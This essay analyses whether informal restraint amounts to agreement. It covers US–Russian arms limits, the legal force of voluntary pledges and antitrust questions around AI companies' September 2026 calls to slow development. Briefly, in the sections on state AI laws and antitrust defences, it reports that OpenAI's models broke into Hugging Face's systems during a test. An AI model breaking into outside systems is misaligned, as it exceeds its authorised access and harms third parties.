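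The cuts were large, and the United States completed most of its own within a few years. Russia reported that it had largely done the same, but the initiatives included no inspections, so outsiders could not confirm this. American officials later complained that Russia had not finished removing weapons from its ground forces, but neither country ever formally ended the initiatives.

Both presidents had strong reasons to act alone. Germany had reunified, so American short-range weapons there could mostly reach only friendly territory. A coup had nearly toppled Gorbachev in August, and both governments worried about who would control thousands of small weapons if the Soviet Union broke up. Bush would probably have made many of his cuts whatever Gorbachev did. Gorbachev's reply is better evidence of an exchange, though it also served his interests. The initiatives therefore look more like two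 helpful decisions, the second prompted by the first, than an agreement in which either side owed the other continued restraint.

### New START after February 2026

New START, a treaty signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. According to the Russian International Affairs Council, the last figures the two governments published were 1,549 Russian warheads in September 2022 and 1,419 American ones in March 2023. The US government later judged in a compliance report that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

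On 22 September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty's expiry if the United States "acts in a similar spirit", according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes reports that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed a six-month informal understanding. A Kremlin spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not.

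The two governments then took different positions in public. Russia's foreign ministry had said it considered itself no longer bound, but on 11 February Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said the Russian moratorium would hold "only while the United States does not exceed the outlined limits", The Moscow Times (2026) reported. He thought the United States was in no hurry to exceed them. Six days later, when asked whether the two sides were quietly keeping to the limits, Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, answered, "I know of no such agreement," according to RFE/RL's *New START*. He added that the treaty's limits no longer bound the United States.

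Putin's offer has not since become an agreement. On 3 March the US Air Force tested a Minuteman III missile carrying more than one unarmed re-entry vehicle, the part that holds a warhead (Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*). The test did not add deployed warheads, but it may have reminded Russia that the United States could add them. In October Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) quoted a Russian deputy foreign minister as saying that there was no bilateral dialogue with the United States, and reported that Moscow's proposals had gone unanswered. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

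It is also hard to tell whether both sides are still below the limits. Interfax (2026) reported an independent estimate that in February the United States had about 1,370 warheads on ballistic missiles and 300 more at bomber bases. New START counted each bomber as a single warhead, whatever it could carry, so this total of about 1,670 is compatible with an American count below the limit of 1,550. Anyone who knew the limit but not the counting rule would have mistaken the total for a breach. The estimate also covers only the month in which the treaty expired, and the treaty's inspections and data exchanges have ended.

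If both countries have stayed below the limits, self-interest could explain it. In 2019 Carnegie Moscow Center noted that the end of an arms agreement need not start an arms race at once, because each side expects the other to match a build-up, has its own view of the forces it needs, and has other uses for the money. The Center suggested that the two governments could declare, jointly or in parallel, that they did not plan to exceed New START's limits. Russia has made a conditional declaration of that kind, but the United States has refused to. On the evidence so far, Russia has made an offer that it is still honouring, or claims to be, and the United States has not accepted it.

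### Signs that separate an agreement from coincidence

In each of these cases, governments made speeches and issued statements, but the link between one side's restraint and the other's was unwritten. Five signs help to show whether that link existed.

A side that gives up something it wanted is more likely to be keeping an unwritten agreement than one that gives up something it had no use for. The value of what it gave up has to be judged as of that time, since a weapon can become obsolete later. Such a sacrifice is suggestive at best, because a government may also make one to please its own voters.

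*Timing.* A response that comes soon after an offer and matches it in content suggests that the offer caused the response. But the two sides may also be reacting to the same event, as Bush and Gorbachev both were to the danger of a Soviet collapse.

*Complaints of breach.* If two sides are only following their own interests, neither breaks an agreement by changing its behaviour. A side that complains that a new missile "breaks the limit we are both keeping" presupposes a shared limit, whereas complaining that the missile "threatens us" is an ordinary protest between rivals.

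*Explanations offered.* When a side accused of breaking a limit argues that it complied, or that the other side broke the limit first, it accepts that the limit applied. A government that says it was never bound may be denying the understanding for domestic reasons while still keeping to it, but a public denial leaves the other side with much less to rely on.

If a state resumes an activity after the other side's breach, this suggests that its restraint was conditional, though an ordinary arms race produces the same pattern. An injured party may also choose to be patient, as Eisenhower was in November 1958, so a failure to resume is only weak evidence that restraint was not conditional.

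Complaints and explanations deserve the most weight, because they are the hardest to account for if there was no understanding.

| Sign | Test moratorium | SALT limits | 1991–92 initiatives | New START after expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly restraint | Some, more as time passed | Yes, though modest | Large cuts, many to unwanted weapons | Unclear |
| Timing | Linked to the start of talks | Matching statements before expiry | Soviet reply in eight days | Russian offer, no formal American reply |
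| Complaints of breach | Yes | Yes, repeatedly | Yes, years later | None needed to explain events so far |
| Explanations offered | Each side pointed to others' tests | Both argued about compliance | Mostly each side's own security | Russia states a condition; the US denies any agreement |
| Resumption after a breach | US resumed two weeks after the Soviet Union | US left, alleging Soviet violations | No general resumption | Threatened by Russia |
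| Best reading | Tacit agreement at first, weaker from 1960 | Tacit agreement until 1986 | Reciprocated unilateral steps | Unaccepted offer |

### What carries over to AI developers

An assessor can look for the same signs among companies. If Alder postponed a profitable release a week after Birch did, told its investors that it was waiting because Birch was, and later accused Birch of breaking an understanding, that would be good evidence of a tacit agreement. If Alder said only that its model had failed an internal safety test, the delay would be weak evidence of one. Unlike the superpowers, companies have a reason to stay silent, because a statement linking their restraint to a rival's could help a plaintiff in an antitrust case.

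The comparison becomes weaker as the number of parties grows. Between two rivals, the threat to resume falls only on the one that cheats. If six developers are holding back and one stops, none of the other five can respond by resuming without also ending its restraint towards the four that are still holding back. Failure also becomes more likely. If each developer has a 90 percent chance of holding back for a year, independently of the rest, two will both do so 81 percent of the time, but six will all do so only 53 percent of the time. A company outside the arrangement can also disrupt it, much as France's tests gave the Soviet Union a reason, or an excuse, to resume its own.

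Hidden training makes breaches harder to observe. Outsiders notice a public release within hours, but a company can train a model for months and use it internally without announcing it. With the payoffs used above and rounds of one month, restraint requires a *d* of at least 0.5 if rivals notice a breach after a month, and about 0.94 if they take a year. Rivals can learn from chip purchases, electricity use and staff who change jobs that a company is computing a lot, but not what it is training. The gain from cheating may also be far larger if a company believes that a short lead could bring lasting dominance. Increasing T from 5 to 20 raises the threshold to about 0.89 even when rivals notice within one round.

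Limits on AI are also harder to state than limits on weapons. "Do not release this model" is nearly as simple as "no gas", but two companies that agreed to improve their models more slowly could sincerely disagree about how fast either was going before. A cap on the computing power used in training can be stated as a number, but better methods let developers get more capable models from the same computing power, so a cap that restrained them one year might not do so the next. Kühn and Williams doubt that AI suits classical arms control regulation, and recommend informal limits on what states do instead of on what they possess. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent would be a limit on visible acts, such as releasing a model or giving customers access to it, but this would leave hidden training largely unrestricted.

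## When the law holds a party to an informal promise

The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, can decide a dispute between governments only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. Judges therefore seldom rule on an unwritten understanding about weapons. Companies are much easier to sue, but anyone who wants to hold one to a safety pledge must find a law that covers the pledge. Contract law usually does so only if the pledge is part of an agreement. Other laws penalise a company for misdescribing what it does, even if it has made no agreement.

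### Promises between governments

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement, governed by international law, between states, "whatever its particular designation". A document's title therefore doesn't settle whether it is a treaty. The International Court of Justice looks at what the text says and the circumstances in which it was written.

In May 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey said in an unsigned communiqué that the ICJ should resolve their dispute over the Aegean seabed. Greece then relied on the communiqué to sue alone. In *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978) the court accepted that a communiqué can be a binding agreement. But after examining the wording and the diplomacy around the leaders' meeting, it found that they had not committed to let either side bring the case alone.

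The court reached the opposite result in *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), which concerned meeting minutes signed by the two countries' foreign ministers in 1990. The court treated the minutes as an international agreement because they listed commitments that the governments had accepted. Bahrain's foreign minister said he had never meant to make a legally binding agreement. The court held that because he had signed such a text, he could not later say he had intended only a political understanding.

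A government can also bind itself without anyone else's agreement. In 1974, while Australia and New Zealand were suing France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific, the French president and his ministers said publicly that the tests would end after that year's series. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases, the ICJ held France to these statements because France had made them publicly and intended to be bound, even though nobody had accepted them or given anything in return. The court added that judges should interpret such statements narrowly. In 1986, a chamber of the same court refused to treat a remark by Mali's president to the press as binding, partly because Mali and its neighbour Burkina Faso could have made an ordinary agreement instead.

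*Peru v. Chile* (2014) is the court's best-known finding of a tacit agreement. A 1954 treaty about small fishing boats referred to a sea boundary between the two countries as if it already existed, and the court inferred that they must have agreed on one. The treaty did not say how far the boundary ran, so the court relied largely on where people had fished in the 1950s and ended the agreed line at 80 nautical miles, rather than the 200 Chile had claimed. The court said that evidence of a tacit legal agreement must be "compelling". Complaints and explanations that would show a historian that an unwritten understanding existed might not be enough to meet that standard.

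The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is drafting guidance on non-binding agreements. In June, *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) proposed five draft conclusions for the Commission to adopt provisionally. Under these conclusions, whether a text is legally binding depends on the participants' shared intention. A clause saying that the text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to show that intention, but other provisions may contradict it, for instance by setting up a way to settle legal disputes. If the text does not address whether it is binding, the assessor weighs all the evidence, including what the participants did afterwards. The Commission has not yet listed what to look for.

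None of this applies directly to AI companies. The draft conclusions leave out private entities, and the ICJ ruled in 1952 that an oil concession between Iran and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was a contract, not a treaty. If governments and companies sign the same declaration, it can be a treaty only among the governments. The cases are still useful for comparison, because companies also issue joint statements, sign lists of commitments and make promises on their own.

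### When a pledge is a contract

Courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries generally look for an offer, an acceptance and *consideration*, which is what each side gives in return for the other's promise. The terms must also be clear enough for a judge to apply. Courts go by what a reasonable person would have understood, so someone who privately didn't mean a promise can still be held to it. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man wrote on the back of a restaurant bill that he would sell his farm for $50,000. He later said he had been joking, but the court made him sell because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously.

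Silence alone is not usually acceptance, but American law allows acceptance by conduct. Alder could argue that Birch accepted its unanswered offer by holding back, but Alder would need evidence that Birch did so in response to the offer. Competition law might also prevent a court from enforcing such a bargain between rivals.

A promise to the public can be a contract if it is definite and requires something in return. In the 1890s the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed, and said it had put £1,000 in the bank to show that it was serious. Louisa Carlill used the smoke ball, caught influenza and won her £100 in an English court. A company that publicly promises to test its models thoroughly asks nobody to do anything in return, and a judge would struggle to decide how much testing counts as thorough.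 The same promise would be much easier to enforce if the company wrote it into a customer's contract and specified the tests.

English courts also require an *intention to create legal relations*. They presume it between businesses, but the parties can rule it out. In *Rose and Frank v. Crompton*, a House of Lords case from the 1920s, paper companies had written that their arrangement was not a "formal or legal agreement" but one to which they "honourably pledge themselves". The judges declined to enforce the arrangement but enforced individual orders the manufacturers had accepted under it. American law doesn't require the parties to think about legal consequences, but making clear that they want none can prevent a contract.

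### Liability to someone who relied on a promise

*Promissory estoppel* lets an American court enforce some promises that lack consideration. The person suing must show that they acted on the promise, that the promisor should have expected it to affect what people did, and that enforcing it is the only way to avoid injustice. The court may award less than the full value of the promise. English courts generally allow promissory estoppel only as a defence, not as the basis of a lawsuit.

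Dan Cohen's case against two Minnesota newspapers shows that a court can enforce a promise through promissory estoppel even when it finds no contract. In 1982 Cohen, who was working for a political campaign, gave reporters documents about a rival candidate after they promised not to name him. Editors at both papers named him anyway, and he lost his job. The state's supreme court found no contract, because reporters and their sources usually regard such a promise as a moral commitment. But in 1992 it upheld a $200,000 award on the basis of promissory estoppel.

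A company could therefore be liable for breaking a pledge that everyone had described as only morally binding, but only to someone who had acted on it. Suppose a developer promised a hospital yearly outside audits of its model, and the hospital paid to build its records system around the model because of that promise. If the audits stopped and the hospital had to switch, it might have a claim. A member of the public who had only felt safer because of the pledge would have no claim. The law is narrower than Scanlon's Principle F, under which a broken assurance can wrong a person even if he changed nothing because of it.

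### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and invested $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In February 2024 he sued in a California state court, alleging that the founders' emails and the company's founding documents formed a "Founding Agreement" to develop AI for the benefit of humanity and not for profit. He claimed breach of contract and promissory estoppel. OpenAI denied that any such agreement existed. Musk withdrew the case that June and filed a broader one in federal court in August.

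The federal court came closest to answering the contract question in March 2025, when Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. She considered it debatable whether Musk's emails and social media posts were enough to establish a contract or a charitable trust. In May 2026, the jury considered two claims against OpenAI, neither of them for breach of contract. The claim for breach of charitable trust alleged that OpenAI had misused money given for a charitable purpose, and the claim for unjust enrichment alleged that it had unfairly kept a benefit at Musk's expense.

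On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, missing a three-year deadline (Fortune, 2026). The jurors took less than two hours and did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that the jurors did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk's own conduct should count against him. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

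The case therefore leaves open whether founders' messages can form an agreement. It does show that anyone who suspects a breach has limited time to sue. This is a problem when a company moves away from a promise gradually, because each step may look too small to sue over while the deadline is already approaching.

### Misleading consumers and investors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under its 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove an agreement or an intent to deceive. A company that chooses to advertise its safety testing must therefore do so truthfully.

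The FTC has long applied this rule to voluntary privacy promises. It accused Facebook of breaking several, and in 2012 the company settled by accepting a formal order on how it handled users' data. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over allegations that it had violated that order. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so the penalty came only after the second round of alleged violations.

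Claims about current practice are the easiest to test. If a developer says that it checks every model for help with biological weapons, the FTC can ask for the results. A promise about next year is harder to test, because a company can change its plans in good faith. The promise is more clearly deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, or continued to advertise a safeguard after dropping it. A pledge that only government officials read may not have influenced consumers.

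The FTC announced an inquiry into AI companies on 30 September 2026, a day after the White House Accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information, each more than 50 pages long. The demands covered safety incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The marketing materials could matter most for a deception case, since they show what the companies told customers. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It had announced no legal action against either company by 4 November, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

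On 14 October eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI under their states' consumer protection laws, alleging that it had advertised ChatGPT as safe even though the product's design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). They want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims. Arizona also argues that OpenAI has abandoned its original public-interest mission, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. Musk made a similar complaint, but Arizona is suing under consumer law and does not have to prove that the founders had an agreement. OpenAI responded that it had introduced protections for different age groups and would keep improving them.

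Investors have a separate claim if a company misleads them. In an ordinary securities fraud case, they must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false statement, and that they relied on it and lost money as a result. But a company must also file a registration statement before selling shares to the public, as Anthropic did in October 2026, and buyers of those shares can sue the company over a material error in it without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

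Courts have been reluctant to treat general statements of values as factual claims. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive broke the company's ethics code, shareholders argued that publishing the code had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2017, calling such codes inherently aspirational. A lawsuit over "We put safety first" would probably fail for the same reason, but investors could disprove a specific statement such as "outside experts tested this model before release."

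### State laws that enforce a company's own safety policy

Three states require large AI developers to follow the safety policies they publish. California passed the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315. All three cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of the duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

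The legislatures built on what companies were already doing. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, but not all of them report consistently enough to protect the public. A large developer must now "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following that framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

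| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended version 27 March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Duty to follow own framework starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
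| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for the penalty | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |

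These laws enforce what each developer has put in its own framework, not the Seoul commitments or any other joint pledge as such. The developer can change its framework, and after a material change it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company that finds a promise too demanding can therefore remove it openly and comply with the weaker version, though it remains answerable for breaches before the change.

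Vague wording can also make it hard to tell whether a developer has kept a commitment. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law. A court deciding the matter would have to interpret a document that OpenAI wrote for itself, much as it would interpret a contract.

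The reporting duties also have gaps. During a test in 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the break-in did not trigger California's law and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a serious break-in can fall outside it.

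The Illinois audits should make breaches easier to find. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have access to unredacted documents and no financial interest in the developer. The developer cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the result. It then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

### Routes by which a pledge can acquire legal force

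The table lists, in simplified form, the main ways American law can hold a party to an informal promise, followed by the rule for governments. Several of these may apply to a single pledge.

| Route | Who may sue | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party, and sometimes a third party whom the contract was meant to benefit | Offer, acceptance, consideration and clear terms; a breach |
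| Promissory estoppel | Someone who acted on the promise | A promise likely to affect what people did; reliance on it; injustice unless the court enforces it |
| Charitable trust | Usually the state attorney general; donors only in some circumstances | That the organisation held money for a particular charitable purpose and used it for something else |
| Federal consumer law | The FTC | A claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to them |
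| State consumer law | The state attorney general, and in many states consumers | Usually a misleading claim or unfair practice; details vary |
| Securities fraud | Investors; the federal securities regulator, which need not prove reliance or loss | A materially false statement made knowingly or recklessly; investors must also show reliance and loss |
| Registration statement | People who bought the shares it covers | A material misstatement or omission; no intent needed against the company |
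| State AI laws | The state attorney general | That a large developer broke its own framework, made a materially misleading statement about it, or missed a required report |
| International law | Another government, if the court has jurisdiction | That the government making the promise intended to be legally bound |

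## Were the September 2026 statements on slowing AI an agreement?

Contract and consumer law can help people who want a company to keep a promise, but competition law can make the promise itself unlawful if the company made it to its rivals. The subscribers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) allege that the companies made each other such an unlawful promise on 12 September 2026. Whether they are right depends on what each executive said and on how much proof of an agreement a court requires.

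### What each executive said

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and that the world lacked the tools to slow the whole field deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Amodei signed, as did senior figures at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but the statement contains no promise to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that the statement helped make the possible need for coordination common knowledge. He said he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

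On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He warned that some coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

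Musk shared the essay about an hour later with the words "Dario is right", according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026). He also reposted a July interview in which he suggested that competitors review one another's models before release. But he then said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

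Altman wrote the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". He called the commitment on evaluators a great idea and added "we will do the same", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). On 14 September he wrote that progress should be slower than it could be, but that slowing did not mean stopping (Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026)).

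Business Standard reported that Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his proposal for an industry-wide standards body. That body would test models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe.

| Speaker | What he endorsed | What he promised outright | What depended on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Slower improvement of AI models | Evaluators with employee-like access to Anthropic | Shared limits on pace, which needed rivals and government support |
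| Altman | Progress slower than it could be | The same access at OpenAI | International coordination, which needed government help |
| Musk | Amodei's argument | Nothing | Nothing he specified |
| Hassabis | The direction of Amodei's essay | Nothing | Any slowdown, which needed severe risks and a new standards body |

Only Amodei and Altman made outright promises, and both promises concerned evaluators rather than the pace of AI development. Support for the call to slow down was also less widespread than the headlines suggested. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta responded without endorsing it, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*.

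### What American courts accept as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. All three require at least two parties acting together, so rivals that only watch and copy one another, such as two petrol stations that match the prices on each other's signs, don't break section 1. An American court looks for evidence that the parties committed themselves to a common plan, whereas a historian might call similar restraint between two governments a tacit agreement.

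Companies rarely write such plans down, so courts accept indirect evidence. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain had sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to set a minimum ticket price for later showings of their films at other cinemas. The distributors largely went along, and nobody could prove that they had discussed it with one another. The Supreme Court still upheld a finding of conspiracy, because each distributor knew that the plan involved the others and stood to lose business if it acted alone. An invitation followed by matching conduct can be enough to show an agreement, even without a reply in words.

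*Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984) limited when courts may infer an agreement. Monsanto had stopped supplying Spray-Rite, a distributor that sold its herbicides at a discount, after other distributors complained. The court said that complaints followed by a cut-off did not alone prove an agreement, since a manufacturer may have its own reasons. A plaintiff also needs evidence that tends to exclude independent action and points to "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Spray-Rite had such evidence and won.

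To avoid early dismissal, plaintiffs must also allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and parallel conduct alone is not enough. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers alleged that regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. They quoted a chief executive who had said publicly that entering another company's territory might make money but would not be right. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed before the customers could demand internal documents, because the former monopolies had obvious reasons of their own not to expand.

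Lawyers call the extra evidence *plus factors*. Examples are private contacts between rivals, an abrupt change of practice that nothing else explains, and conduct that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same.

Public statements can also be evidence of an agreement. In 2016 a federal judge let travellers pursue a claim that four large American airlines had agreed to limit how many seats they offered, partly because executives had talked publicly of "capacity discipline". But those travellers could also point to years of restrained growth, while the AI subscribers sued six days after the statements they complain about.

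If nobody accepts an invitation to collude, there is no agreement for section 1 to prohibit. The FTC can still act against the invitation under the FTC Act. It did so in 2006 against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to signal terms for ending a price war. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under that act.

### The European idea of a concerted practice

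European Union law also prohibits *concerted practices*. In 1972 the EU's Court of Justice described these as coordination in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without going as far as an agreement. A company can take part largely by listening. If a rival tells it privately about future plans, and it stays in the market without distancing itself, the court presumes that the company took the information into account.

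Public statements carry less legal risk than private talks, but they can still break the law. In 1993 the court held that wood pulp producers' advance price announcements to their customers did not in themselves break the law, because they did not reduce each producer's uncertainty about what the others would do. A European authority would probably be more interested in any private talks between the companies about the timing of their models than in the September posts.

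The restriction does not have to concern prices. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers the equivalent of about a billion dollars after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and agreed not to go beyond what the law required. Both cases concern rivals limiting how fast they improve a product, although the carmakers' agreement held back a public benefit and the AI companies say they want to prevent harm.

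### The subscribers' case

The subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in San Francisco on 18 September. The four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to Legal 500, their theory is that Amodei's essay was an offer and his rivals' messages the same day were public acceptances. The Associated Press reported that they also allege the coordination began to take shape months earlier, and that they point to the July statement. They claim slower progress harms them by making a subscription less valuable.

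The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own or asking the government for regulation or an exemption. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes them as saying that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The Supreme Court took a similar view in 1978, when a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. If the subscribers can prove an agreement to slow down, that precedent will make the agreement hard to justify on safety grounds.

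SpaceXAI asked the judge to separate it from the case and tried to invoke arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. The subscribers opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate the company. That appears to be the latest ruling as of early December, and it did not decide whether there was an agreement.

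### The test applied to each statement

American law generally protects rivals who jointly ask the government to act, even if the action would reduce competition, and this protection covers the signatories' request in the July statement. The subscribers can still use the statement's passage about competitive pressure to argue that none of the companies would have slowed without the others.

Amodei's promise about evaluators is unlikely to be an offer to collude, because he made it without conditions and it doesn't restrict what Anthropic may build or sell.

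Amodei's call for coordination resembles the cinema manager's letter, since the plan works only if rivals join in. Unlike the manager, Amodei said some of the plan would need government support first. The companies can argue that he was proposing something for later, if the government allowed it. The subscribers can reply that he also wrote "We must slow the pace", without that condition.

Altman's reply "We will do the same" is the clearest acceptance anyone gave that day, but it refers to evaluators. His remark that progress should be slower than it could be is closer to what the subscribers need. He made it in messages arguing that companies should first do what they could on their own, which suggests a decision OpenAI could make alone. But he also wrote that every frontier company "must deliver on this", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities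 Race Ahead*, and that he looked forward to working out the best standards with colleagues across the industry.

Musk replied that research is unlikely to slow, which is hardly an agreement to slow it. He also suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities. That would matter more to subscribers, since they pay for what companies release, but he did not say that any company would do it.

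In his reply, Hassabis endorsed a direction and a standards body that did not yet exist, but he did not commit Google to a slower pace.

Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes the three rivals as endorsing "variations" of Amodei's proposal. That description favours the companies, because if they endorsed different versions, they may not have agreed to the same plan.

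The evidence from outside the posts is more mixed. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Infobae, citing Wired, reports that OpenAI had asked lawmakers whether a coordinated pause would break antitrust law. The companies' private contacts gave them an opportunity to discuss the pace of AI development, but neither report proves that they did.

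The companies can also point to independent reasons for caution. OpenAI said in August that it had temporarily slowed its scaling after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems and early tests suggested that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI was already slowing, then, before Amodei published his essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's later steps "voluntary and unilateral". This fits the defence, but he wrote it in November, when the lawsuit gave him a reason to choose those words.

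Lack of harm is another likely defence. An agreement can violate section 1 before anyone acts on it, but subscribers who want damages must show that it caused them a loss. They can seek a court order based on a threatened loss.

On the public record, the statements probably do not amount to an agreement to slow down. In them, rivals expressed a shared opinion, and two companies made similar promises about evaluators. Private documents could change that conclusion. An email in which two companies compared dates for their next training runs would be stronger evidence than all the posts together. So would a company's objection that a rival had gone faster than agreed, since similar objections helped to identify unwritten agreements in arms control. The subscribers may never see such documents unless their legal complaint meets the *Twombly* standard. The speed of the replies and the private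 contacts give them a chance of meeting it, though not a strong one.

### Sharing safety tests and agreeing to slow down

An agreement between companies may still be lawful. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering the companies' reasons for them. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Suppose Alder discovers a way to trick models into giving instructions for a weapon, and warns Birch. Both fix the problem, and each still decides for itself when to release. Legal 500 reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers this kind of cooperation lawful, including joint safety tests and sharing information about threats. The American antitrust agencies took a similar position on cybersecurity in 2014. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that their statement covered technical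 information such as attack signatures, and does not necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or release dates.

Suppose Alder and Birch agree that neither will release a new model before June. Vinson & Elkins thinks the rule of reason would be a fragile defence, because an agreement between rivals to produce less is close to the core of what antitrust law prohibits.

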